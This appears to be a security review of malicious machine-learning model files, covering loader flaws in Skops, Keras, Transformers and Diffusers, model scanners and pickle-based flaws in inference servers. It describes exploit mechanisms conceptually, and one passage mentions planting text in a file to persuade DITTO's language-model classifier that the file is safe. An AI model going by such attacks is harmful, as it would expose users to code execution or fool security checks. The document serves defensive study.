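Skops relies on the user to decide which types in a scikit-learn model file to trust. Before loading the file, the user gets a list of the types that Skops doesn't trust by default, reviews them, and passes the approved ones to the loader. The loader stops if it finds any other untrusted type. This can work only if the list correctly describes what the file will make Skops do. Digregorio and colleagues found two flaws that made the list wrong.

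One flaw in Skops involved Python's `operator` module, a collection of functions for basic operations. An entry in a Skops file that uses this module has two text fields, one for the module and one for the function. Skops joined the two into a single name for the user to approve, but when it loaded the model, it ignored the module field and looked up the function in `operator`. In the researchers' example, the user approves `sklearn.SGDRegressor.call`, which looks like part of a standard scikit-learn model, and Skops runs `operator.call`, which calls any function it receives (CVE-2025-54412).

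The other flaw involved entries that fetch an attribute of an object, meaning one of its functions or pieces of data. Each entry has fields for a module, a class and the attribute's name. Skops showed the user the module and class, but used the attribute name to decide what to fetch. An attacker could put anything in the module and class fields, such as `builtins.int`, Python's whole-number type. An attacker could then chain several such entries to get from a legitimate scikit-learn object to functions that run text as code (CVE-2025-54413).

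Even a careful user could not have caught this, because the harmless name on the list had no connection with what ran. In the first case, Skops 0.12.0 now requires the module field to be `operator`. In the second, it compares the declared module and class with the real object and adds the attribute's name to the list for review. The user now sees accurate names but still has to know which are dangerous, which a data scientist may never have had a reason to learn.

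A third Skops flaw resembles the one with `.h5` files. Skops can generate a model card, a page of documentation about a model, and loads the model to do so. Real Skops files are ZIP archives, and if the file was not one, Skops silently switched to joblib, a loader based on pickle. Skops checked the file's contents rather than its name, so a pickle with a name ending in `.skops` also triggered the switch (CVE-2025-54886). Since version 0.13.0, the user has to permit pickle explicitly. Keras had instead extended its protection to the old format, which is less work for users but means the developers have to keep defending code they would like to retire.

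### A field in a Transformers configuration

Hugging Face's `trust_remote_code` setting offers a simpler guarantee than safe mode. When it is off, which is the default, Transformers should not run Python files that came with a model. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how an attacker could bypass this protection with a single text field (CVE-2026-4372).

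When Transformers loads a model, it copies every field of the model's `config.json` onto an object in memory. Most fields hold plain facts, such as the size of the vocabulary. But Transformers also copied fields intended only for its internal use, whose names start with an underscore. One of these selects the code for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. Transformers can download faster attention kernels from the Hugging Face hub, so if the field contained text of the form "owner/repository", Transformers fetched that repository and imported it as a Python package, which ran the package's code.

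An attacker therefore needed to upload a repository containing malicious Python and an ordinary-looking model whose configuration pointed to that repository. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` off would run the Python without seeing a warning.

The developers had anticipated part of this. Transformers deleted the internal field when it saved a configuration, and when it loaded one, it replaced the public version of the setting with the user's own choice. But it did not delete the internal field during loading, which is when an attacker's file would come in.

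Version 5.3.0, released in March 2026, contains two repairs. Transformers no longer copies that internal field or a similar one from the file, and it no longer loads kernels from outside Hugging Face's own kernel collection unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. Pluto Security correctly objects that the first repair is a list of forbidden names, which protects only against fields the developers thought of. This matters less because of the second repair, which would still block outside kernels by default if someone found another field that leads to the kernel loader.

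Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, in the 27 weeks before the fix. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people were at risk, because companies' automated systems often download the same package repeatedly and the flaw worked only on machines that also had an optional package called `kernels`. That package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, 0.7% as many. The comparison is rough, because one download can end up on many machines, but it is hard to reconcile with Pluto Security's statement that `kernels` is the default in every setup that runs models on GPUs. The company argues more convincingly that machines with `kernels` are unusually valuable because they tend to hold cloud passwords and company data.

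GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change in 4.56.0. The GCVE entry's EPSS score, which estimates how likely attackers are to use the flaw within the next 30 days, was about 0.5% on 2 September 2026. Pluto Security doesn't describe any real attack that used the flaw.

### Checking first and loading later in Diffusers

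Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It also uses `trust_remote_code`, because some models need their own Python code to connect their parts. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe how the library applied the setting to a model on the hub:

1. Diffusers fetched the model's configuration file and the list of files in its repository.
2. It checked whether these called for custom Python. If they did and the user had not allowed it, loading stopped.
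3. It downloaded the rest of the repository.
4. It read the configuration again, this time from the disk, and worked out which Python file to use, if any.
5. It imported that file, which ran it.

Diffusers made the check in step 2 but ran the code in step 5, so any difference between what it found in step 2 and what it found in step 4 let an attacker bypass the setting. Zaban and Shani identified two such differences, and another researcher, known on GitHub as Vancir, identified three more. Diffusers 0.38.0 had fixed all five by early May 2026, nearly three months before Zaban and Shani published the details.

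One difference came from a file name. If a user doesn't ask for a custom pipeline, Python represents the missing name with the special value `None`. In step 4, Diffusers added ".py" to the name and looked for `None.py`. It didn't look for that file in step 2, so a repository containing it passed the check, and Diffusers then ran the file (CVE-2026-44827). The model could still produce normal pictures, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

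Timing could also cause a difference, because steps 1 and 3 separately requested the newest version of the repository from the hub. If the attacker changed the configuration between the two requests, Diffusers checked the harmless version and ran the hostile one (CVE-2026-45804). Zaban and Shani measured the gap between the requests at about 0.3 seconds.

That gap is too short to catch a chosen victim, but an attacker gets many chances with a popular model. Suppose 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, at even intervals. One person starts every 8.64 seconds, so a single change has about a 3.5% chance of falling into somebody's gap, and the attacker would need about 29 changes to catch one person on average. Each change could also expose the attack, because until the attacker reverses it, new visitors fail the check in step 2 and see a message about custom code. Users can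 avoid the problem by requesting one fixed version of a repository instead of the newest.

In Vancir's three cases, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513, the check either didn't run or looked at the wrong files. In one, the user combined a model from one repository with a pipeline from another, and Diffusers searched the first repository's file list for the second one's code. In the other two, the model was already on the user's disk, so Diffusers skipped the download function and the check inside it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains, as Zaban and Shani do, that the check was part of downloading when it should have been where the library loads the code. Version 0.38.0 moved it there, so it now runs regardless of how the file reached the disk.

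Zaban and Shani also reported a related problem in Transformers that affects users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. A user may read a model's code, find it harmless and agree to run it. In some cases, Transformers then requested the code from the hub again without specifying the version it had already looked up. If the owner had changed the code in between, the user ran code they had never read. Transformers printed a warning about the new file but still ran it. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the report.

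A milder flaw in Transformers saved code to the disk without running it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, concerns models that come with their own code for generating text. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of Transformers copied this code into a folder on the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed there (CVE-2026-80047).

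The setting served its main purpose here, and the leftover file does nothing by itself. CERT/CC warns that a program that reuses the folder might later run the file while loading a model the user trusts, but it doesn't describe a working attack. Hugging Face had not provided a fix or a statement by 1 September 2026, and CERT/CC recommended checking or emptying the folder periodically.

### What users take the settings to mean

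A flawed setting does more harm if people rely on it completely. Digregorio and colleagues therefore surveyed people who work with machine learning, recruiting them through social media and direct contact without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the analysis covers the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. They rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running four short scripts that load a shared model, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

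| | Keras, `safe_mode` off | Keras, `safe_mode` on | PyTorch, `weights_only` off | PyTorch, `weights_only` on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean comfort out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried about arbitrary code execution | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Eight respondents still worried with safe mode on, and four of them were security specialists. Only four of the 44 respondents from other fields (about 9%) worried. In a separate question, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub that scans its files, such as Hugging Face.

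It is reasonable to feel more comfortable with safe mode on, because it blocks the easiest attack, but respondents' worry fell too far. The setting seems to have led most of them to stop considering the possibility of an attack.

The word "safe" may have reassured people too much when `safe_mode` was on, but it probably also warned them when it was off. In the survey, 44 people worried about code execution when they saw `safe_mode=False`, and only 28 when they saw `weights_only=False`, which is just as dangerous because either setting lets a file run any code. The survey can't separate the effect of the name from other differences between the two frameworks. For instance, the PyTorch script with `weights_only` on also required the user to get the model's code separately, which some may have seen as a risk.

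Digregorio and colleagues call the results indicative, not representative. The sample of 53 is small, and people who answer a survey they found on social media may differ from those who don't. The researchers tested the increase in comfort for Keras and found it very unlikely to be due to chance, but such a test can't correct for who chose to answer. The respondents also saw both versions of each script, which probably drew their attention to the one word that changed. In ordinary work, someone who copies a loading command from a tutorial may not notice the setting.

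### Why the checks fail, and why to keep them

The Keras allowlist failed because it checked where a function came from, not what the function could do. This kind of mistake is likely wherever a file can name parts of a large library, because the library's developers wrote those parts for trusted callers. For example, `get_file` is a good download function, but it became dangerous when a stranger's file could set its arguments.

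In most of the other flaws, the library either checked one thing and used another, or had a second way of loading a model that skipped the check. Skops made the first mistake with its names, and Diffusers made it with its two readings of a configuration. When this mistake depends on timing, programmers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it has been familiar in ordinary software for decades. The `.h5` files, the joblib fallback, models already on the disk and the TorchScript flaw in PyTorch are all examples of the second mistake.

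The most convincing repairs check the exact value that the dangerous action will use, immediately before the action runs. Diffusers 0.38.0 does this, as does the consent rule for kernels in Transformers 5.3.0. The check for the Lambda layer in Keras 3.14.0 was also in the right place, but it still let code through because of how it handled an empty value. Even so, one check at the point of loading is much easier to review than separate checks along every route to it.

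Google's team is probably right that nobody can guarantee a safe mode for a format that describes arbitrary Python objects, but these settings are still worth using and repairing. An attacker can put any command in a Lambda layer when safe mode is off, but otherwise needs a flaw that works in the victim's version, and sometimes also an extra package or lucky timing within a third of a second. A restricted loader also blocks the pickle calls that most known malicious models rely on. Attackers could move to subtler methods as more people use restricted loaders, but those methods take more work and stop working when the victim upgrades.

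The main argument against the settings is that they seem to create false confidence, as the survey suggests. Developers can reduce that confidence without weakening the protection. Google's team conceded that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name". Digregorio and colleagues recommend describing such features as attempts to block known attacks, and requiring users to turn on insecure old formats explicitly. They still consider using the settings a positive step. Pluto Security recommends treating any model load as running code, whatever the settings, and keeping passwords away from the process that loads the model.

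## Can a model file be checked before it is loaded?

A scanner can read the instructions in a model file without running them, which is enough to catch the crudest attacks. But no scanner can prove that a file is safe. Scanners miss dangerous functions that aren't on their lists, and they can't check files they can't open. They also flag so many harmless models that a warning is weak evidence of an attack.

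### How a scanner works

Most scanners are static, meaning that they don't run the file. For a pickle, a static scanner typically takes five steps:

1. It finds the pickle in the model file, which may involve opening a ZIP archive.
2. It translates the bytes into pickle instructions.
3. It collects the names of the functions and classes that those instructions import.
4. It compares the names with one or more lists.
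5. It gives the file a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

The eight-step pickle described earlier imported only `collections.OrderedDict`, so it would normally pass. If it imported `os.system`, the scanner would find that name in step 3 and could warn the user before any command ran.

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous and passes everything else. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, accepts only names on an allowlist. PickleScan uses both kinds of list, which leaves a middle group of unfamiliar names that are on neither. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded pickles and labels them "safe", "caution" or "unsafe".

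A dynamic scanner loads the file and monitors what happens. ModelTracer, for example, records the requests that the loading program makes to the operating system. Because loading the file runs any malicious code in it, the scan has to run on an isolated machine.

Hugging Face also uses Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, to check the files in public repositories. A scanner from JFrog and the general virus scanner ClamAV check files too. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on the site.

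### What the lists leave out

Like the lists of forbidden names in Keras and Transformers, a denylist blocks only what its author thought of. Python and its add-on packages contain too many functions for anyone to review them all.

Kellas and colleagues ran the scanner ModelScan on 84 files labelled malicious, and it missed nine. Five used functions that weren't on its denylist. Three loaded a further payload through functions the scanner didn't follow. The last had instructions after the first STOP instruction, where ModelScan stopped reading. Those later instructions wouldn't run in normal loading, but another malicious file could start them. The developers can add the five missing functions to the denylist, but that won't help detect files that use other unlisted functions.

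A function that is harmless in itself can also be dangerous because of what it leads to. JFrog (2025) describes a model that Hugging Face had marked as safe. When loaded, the model used a function from the Transformers library to download and load a second model, which was malicious.

ModelTracer uses a denylist of actions rather than function names. It raises an alarm only if the loading program starts another program, opens or uses a network connection, or changes a file's permissions. It missed 40 of the 84 files because it doesn't treat reading or overwriting the victim's files as suspicious. Newer attacks also get past scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested malicious files on ten scanners, and one kind of file had an evasion rate of 63%.

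An allowlist avoids that problem but, like `weights_only`, rejects some legitimate models. Some functions don't belong on either list. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a part of an object by name. YOLO models, which find objects in pictures, use it to fetch the function that runs their detection layer, but an attacker could use it to fetch `system` from the `os` module. A scanner that checks only the name `getattr` can't distinguish these uses.

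### Files that load but don't scan

Scanners and frameworks usually have separate code for finding the pickle in a model file, and the two don't always get the same result. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven malicious files from earlier research that were packaged in ways a framework could open. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling failed to scan any of them. The Diffusers library had the same weakness, since it loaded something other than what it had checked.

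A failed scan does little harm if the user knows it failed and treats the file as unchecked, but a hub may show the result as "no issue".

Checking the weights doesn't help either. An attacker could copy a well-known PyTorch model's weights exactly and add one function call to the pickle that assembles them. The model would work just as well as the original, but loading it would run the attacker's command. Even a clean result for a safetensors file doesn't cover the configuration and Python files in the same repository.

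### Eleven files on Hugging Face

Digregorio and colleagues tested whether the scanners on Hugging Face would stop the Keras and Skops attacks they had discovered. With the site's permission, they uploaded undisguised, working attacks that opened a command prompt. They also uploaded several ordinary Keras files for comparison. The flaws had been public for several weeks, which gave the scanners' developers some time to respond.

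Four scanners checked each of the eleven files. PickleScan returned "not a pickle" and ClamAV returned "no issue" for every file, so the table shows only the other two scanners.

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.keras`, system function posing as a layer (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, turns safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906) | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
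| `.h5`, malicious Lambda layer (CVE-2025-9905) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.skops`, misleading attribute (CVE-2025-54413) | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| `.skops`, misleading function name (CVE-2025-54412) | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
| Pickle with a `.skops` name (CVE-2025-54886) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
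| `.h5`, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| `.keras`, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| `.h5`, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| `.keras`, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Four of the seven malicious files were labelled "Unsafe", two were labelled "Safe" and one received no label. Two of the four harmless files were also labelled "Unsafe".

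The two Skops attacks passed because none of the scanners supported the format. JFrog's result, "not a model", hints at this, but Protect AI's "no issue" looks the same as the result of a completed check. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* doesn't list Skops among the formats its scanner covers. Hugging Face introduced Skops as a secure way to share models, which makes the "Safe" label more misleading.

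PickleScan missed the real pickle because of the file's extension. The researchers uploaded the same file with other extensions, and PickleScan flagged it when the extension was `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` or `.onnx`, but not when it was `.json`, `.skops` or `.keras`.

Hugging Face uses the most severe scanner result as a file's final label. This corrected JFrog's miss in the first row, but it also means that one scanner's false alarm is enough to label a harmless file "Unsafe". JFrog reported malicious code in the harmless Lambda layers, which did nothing, although it had criticised other scanners in its 2025 announcement for flagging Lambda layers without looking at the code inside them.

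Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, and the companies may have changed their scanners since. But the test does show that a "Safe" label can mean that nothing on the site could check the file.

### Flagged models and malicious models

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or almost seven per flagged model. These are counts of warnings, though they are sometimes quoted as counts of attacks. A warning can be a false alarm, and Protect AI's scanner flagged both of the harmless Lambda layers above.

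In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Plenty of legitimate models also run code, so being able to do so doesn't make a model malicious.

Most of the warnings that people have checked were false. JFrog examined all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded in March 2025 that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog was advertising a competing scanner at the time, but Qin and colleagues later got a similar result from 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 files labelled "unsafe" by hand and found no malicious behaviour. The sample left out obscure repositories, where attackers may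 have more success.

Counts of confirmed malicious models are much smaller. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91. Pradhan and colleagues report that the 91 came from about 760,000 models, or roughly one in 8,400, and that ModelTracer found 14 in 12,793, or about one in 900. The two searches used different tools on different samples, so neither rate can be applied to the whole site.

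JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) gives the newest count, 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. Some steal passwords or open a connection through which an attacker can control the machine. Others run system commands, a category broad enough to include researchers' demonstrations. JFrog also counted 1.4 million new packages on Hugging Face in 2025. If all 495 malicious models were among them, they would make up about one in 2,800. The number of known malicious models is growing, but so are the hub and the number of people searching it for such models.

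### What false alarms cost on a large hub

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. The calculation below illustrates this with an assumed error rate.

Suppose a hub has 2 million models and the rate of 91 in 760,000 applies to all of them. It then has about 240 malicious models. Suppose also that a scanner catches every one of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless models:

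false alarms = 0.01 × (2,000,000 − 240) ≈ 20,000

The scanner flags about 20,240 models, of which 240 are malicious. A flagged model therefore has a 1.2% chance of being malicious, even though the scanner correctly classifies 99% of harmless models and all malicious ones. Doubling the number of malicious models would raise the chance to only 2.3%.

At ten minutes per model, checking every flag would take one person about 3,400 hours, or around two years of full-time work. Another 1.4 million uploads a year would add 38 false alarms a day. Ten minutes is probably too little for many models. To clear one popular flair model, Kellas and colleagues had to read its pickle instructions and then the library's source code to see whether those instructions were normal.

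The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many models the scanner has to check. Qin and colleagues found pickles in only 9.3% of the 10,023 popular, recent repositories they sampled. If a tenth of the hub's models contained a pickle and the scanner could safely ignore the rest, it would raise 2,000 false alarms instead of 20,000. So moving to simpler formats makes scanning more useful for the pickles that remain.

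A hub can also make its scanner less sensitive, but the scanner then misses more attacks. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless models (6.3%), well above the assumed 1%, and still missed nine malicious ones.

### PickleBall allows only what the library needs

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which identifies the functions a library needs to rebuild its own models and blocks all others. This avoids having to decide whether a file is malicious. The user has to know which library made the model and the model's class.

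1. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting with the model's class.
2. If a class has its own function for rebuilding objects, PickleBall allows model files to import and call that function. It then examines the types of the function's arguments.
3. If a class has no such function, PickleBall allows files to import the class. It then examines the class's subclasses and the types of data its objects contain.
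4. It repeats this for every class it finds until none are left. The result is a policy, made up of a list of permitted imports and a shorter list of permitted calls.
5. When the user loads a model, a modified pickle reader enforces the policy. If a file imports something that isn't permitted, the reader substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it.

Suppose a model contains a tensor, and the library rebuilds tensors by calling a function that reads weights from a file. The policy lets a pickle import the model's class and that function, but call only the function. If the pickle also imports `os.system`, it gets a dummy instead, and loading stops when the pickle tries to call it.

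The dummies are there because the analysis sometimes misses classes. For example, 12 flair models contained records of their training that used classes PickleBall hadn't found. The models still loaded correctly because nothing used those records.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and the 84 files labelled malicious. For the two scanners in the table, "stopped" means the scanner raised an alarm.

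| Tool | Malicious files stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's advantage over PyTorch's `weights_only` setting comes entirely from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. `weights_only` loaded none of their 95 models, and PickleBall loaded 46. For the other 12 libraries, `weights_only` loaded every model and PickleBall failed on two, so users of those libraries gain nothing from PickleBall. Users of flair gain a lot, because PickleBall loaded 17 of its 18 models and flair otherwise turns `weights_only` off.

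YOLO had the worst results, with only 19 of 63 models loading. Many of the failed models referred to the same class by different names, so the name in the file didn't match the one in the policy. Others failed because someone had added data to them after creating them, or because they loaded a second pickle while running.

PickleBall isn't fully automatic yet. Its code analyser can't handle some Python features, so the researchers had to change about 10 to 100 lines of source code in each of five of the 16 libraries. The analyser also can't process much of PyTorch, so PickleBall uses the `weights_only` allowlist for those parts. Once a library is ready, creating a policy takes a median of 14 seconds, and loading with PickleBall is less than 2% slower.

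The policies are also much broader than any one model requires. The flair models used 34 imports and six calls, but their policy permitted 1,186 imports and 62 calls. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they couldn't test for one with their malicious files, which all relied on functions that no policy allowed. One of the 84 files may not have been malicious, since Qin and colleagues found it harmless when they ran it in isolation.

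### Judging a call by its context

Qin and colleagues tried to solve the `getattr` problem by looking at how a file uses each function. Their scanner, DITTO, starts the framework's own loader to find the same pickle the user would load, and takes over just before the pickle runs. It works through the instructions but replaces risky imports and calls with labelled placeholders. It then removes routine steps from the resulting record, cutting the average length from 2,995 steps to 404, and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as probably benign or probably malicious, with an explanation.

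The researchers compared DITTO with three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO's figures are averages of three runs.

| Scanner | Files scanned (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages exclude files that a scanner failed to process, so PickleScan's 0% leaves out the seven malicious files with unusual packaging. Its false-alarm rate also seems to include warnings about unfamiliar names, which Hugging Face would show as "caution".

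DITTO's results are impressive, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves, partly from files they had used to show what other scanners miss. The harmless files also aren't a random sample. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had wrongly flagged 21 others.

DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The default model, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, produced 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven of them, its output explained why the file was harmless but still labelled it malicious.

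An attacker could also put text in the file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO still detected the attack when the researchers tried this in a preliminary test, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work. Because the scan uses the framework's own loader, a malicious file could exploit any memory bug in that code.

Malicious files made up almost 9% of the benchmark, far more than on a real hub. On the imaginary hub with 2 million models, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce 14,000 false alarms alongside 240 real attacks. DITTO is better suited to a company that checks the models it is about to use. A company that checked 50 models a year could expect about one false alarm every three years, and DITTO would give it the relevant instructions to review.

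## How does one flaw spread to many projects and companies?

A company that checks every model it downloads still runs code from many outside projects. Flaws in that code spread when developers copy it into new projects or other packages depend on it. An attacker can also tamper with an official release, which then reaches everyone who installs it. Many of the flaws below are in services that accept messages without a login, because the developers expected only trusted machines to reach them.

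### ShadowMQ and the copied socket

A large language model often runs as several processes that exchange messages, sometimes across several machines. Many inference servers use the ZeroMQ library for this. Its Python version has a convenience function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and passes the bytes straight to pickle. Pickle calls the functions named in a message, so anyone who can connect can run code on the server. ZeroMQ doesn't require a password unless the developer sets one up.

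Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* (November 2025) describes how the company found this combination in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building on its Llama models. Oligo's researchers then found nearly the same code in several other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | CVE | State of the repair in Oligo's account |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
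| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent the message, May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | Still vulnerable |

The best evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also says that Modular's server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, but Oligo gives no such example for Meta's or NVIDIA's code. Meta's flaw was the first one Oligo found, but the copying it documents starts with vLLM. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) therefore goes further than the evidence when it calls Meta's flaw the root cause.

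Some of the projects may have made the mistake independently. `recv_pyobj` is the easiest way to receive a Python object through ZeroMQ. Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about functions like it, and that code-writing assistants tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

Copying code makes a flaw harder to track than an ordinary dependency does. The CVE for vLLM's flaw named vLLM, so a scanner for vulnerable packages would miss the flaw on a machine that runs only SGLang, even though SGLang contains the same lines. A fix in vLLM also doesn't reach SGLang unless someone working on SGLang notices it and makes the same change by hand.

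The repairs also stop different attacks. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. This stops attackers who don't have the key, but one who takes over a legitimate machine gets the key and may be able to attack the other machines. Meta's change to JSON removes the function calls, so an attacker could do much less with a stolen key.

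Oligo lists vLLM as fixed, while The Hacker News reports that vLLM's developers avoided the flaw by changing the default engine without repairing the old one. The advice for most users is the same either way, but anyone who deliberately kept the old engine would have been wrong to assume that "fixed" applied to them.

### The pattern after the warning

The same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle kept appearing after Oligo's report, including several times in SGLang. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* describes two flaws (CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060) that let an attacker run code without logging in if the affected feature was open to the network. One feature generates images and other media, and the other divides the work of answering a request between machines. CERT/CC says version 0.5.10 addresses both flaws. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* recorded another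 ZeroMQ socket in SGLang that accepted pickles without a login, this time in a backup feature.

Two other inference projects had the same flaw. Lutra Security's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) describes a socket in KTransformers that accepted connections on every network interface of the machine. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy checked whether a message was of the expected type only after pickle had processed it, when an attacker's code would already have run. These cases show how common the pattern is, but they don't show how it got into each project or prove that anyone copied it.

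Several of the flaws are in features that move the KV cache, the server's store of intermediate results. Some operators use one group of machines to read the user's text and another to write the answer, so the cache must be sent between them. If a model needs 128 kilobytes of cache for each word fragment, a document of 10,000 fragments produces 1.28 gigabytes. Developers therefore have a strong reason to work on fast connections between machines, and they can repeat the same mistake in each new one.

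### LMCache in October 2026

LMCache is open-source software that stores KV caches so that servers such as vLLM can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the processes that run the model connect to it through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026, JFrog disclosed that a single message to this server could let an attacker run code without logging in (CVE-2026-105192). JFrog gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that day that no fixed version existed.

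The attack needs four things to happen:

1. An operator sets the server to listen on an address that other machines can reach. By default it listens only to programs on its own machine.
2. The attacker connects to the port. The server doesn't ask who is connecting.
3. The attacker sends a message in MessagePack, a compact format for structured data. MessagePack lets developers define extra types of their own, and LMCache had defined one whose contents it passed to pickle.
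4. LMCache unpacks the contents while it is still reading the message, before it checks what type of message it is. The attacker's code runs with the permissions of the LMCache process, which on the project's official container images means full control inside the container.

Modular, too, used MessagePack to repair its server. The LMCache flaw shows that changing the format helps only if no part of the new format leads back to pickle. Searching for known bad code can also miss such flaws. A search for `recv_pyobj` would find the LMDeploy flaw but miss the one in LMCache, which reached pickle through a different function.

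The flaw first appeared in version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a year after Meta's repair and a month before Oligo published its account. It stayed in every stable release up to 0.5.5. Oligo's warning came too late for the first affected version, but the developers and everyone else had another eleven months to act on it.

A fix came soon after the flaw became public. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a database entry dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as repaired. That version replaces pickle with a restricted use of MessagePack and reduces the server's exposure to the network. According to the entry's machine-written analysis, the official containers also no longer run with full permissions.

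Removing pickle doesn't fix all of LMCache's flaws, because it had other services without a login. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more CVEs published on 7 October, all of which affect versions up to 0.5.5 and none of which needs pickle. The most serious concerned a service that accepts and runs scripts (CVE-2026-107204). Another let anyone who could reach a management port read the passwords and keys stored in the server's environment, or delete other customers' cached data (CVE-2026-107206). The site reports no known attacks using any of the four.

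### A video four layers down

A dependency is a package that another package needs in order to work. Installing an inference server also installs its dependencies, their dependencies, and so on. The risks add up even if each package is fairly safe. Suppose an installation has 150 packages and each has a 2% chance of a serious flaw becoming public in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, and the average is about three a year.

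A vLLM flaw disclosed in early 2026 (CVE-2026-22778) shows how deep in a project's dependencies such a flaw can be. When a user sends a video to a model that accepts video, vLLM uses OpenCV to extract the frames. OpenCV's Python package contains a copy of FFmpeg. FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that some videos use, could write past the end of its buffer.

To turn such an error into code execution, an attacker usually has to get around address randomisation, and vLLM leaked the information needed. If a user sent a damaged picture, vLLM returned the image library Pillow's full error message, which included a memory address. An attacker could send a damaged picture to learn the address, then a crafted video to use it. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the problem, which didn't affect servers that handle no video.

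This attack would have been hard for the developers of any one project to spot. Pillow's message helps a programmer working on their own computer. FFmpeg's developers can't know that a model server will run their decoder on files from strangers. The vLLM developers could have known, but FFmpeg is compiled into the OpenCV package, so it doesn't appear in the list of packages that Python's installer shows. A scanner that reads only this list finds OpenCV and its version number, but to detect the flaw it would also need a record of which FFmpeg version that OpenCV release contains.

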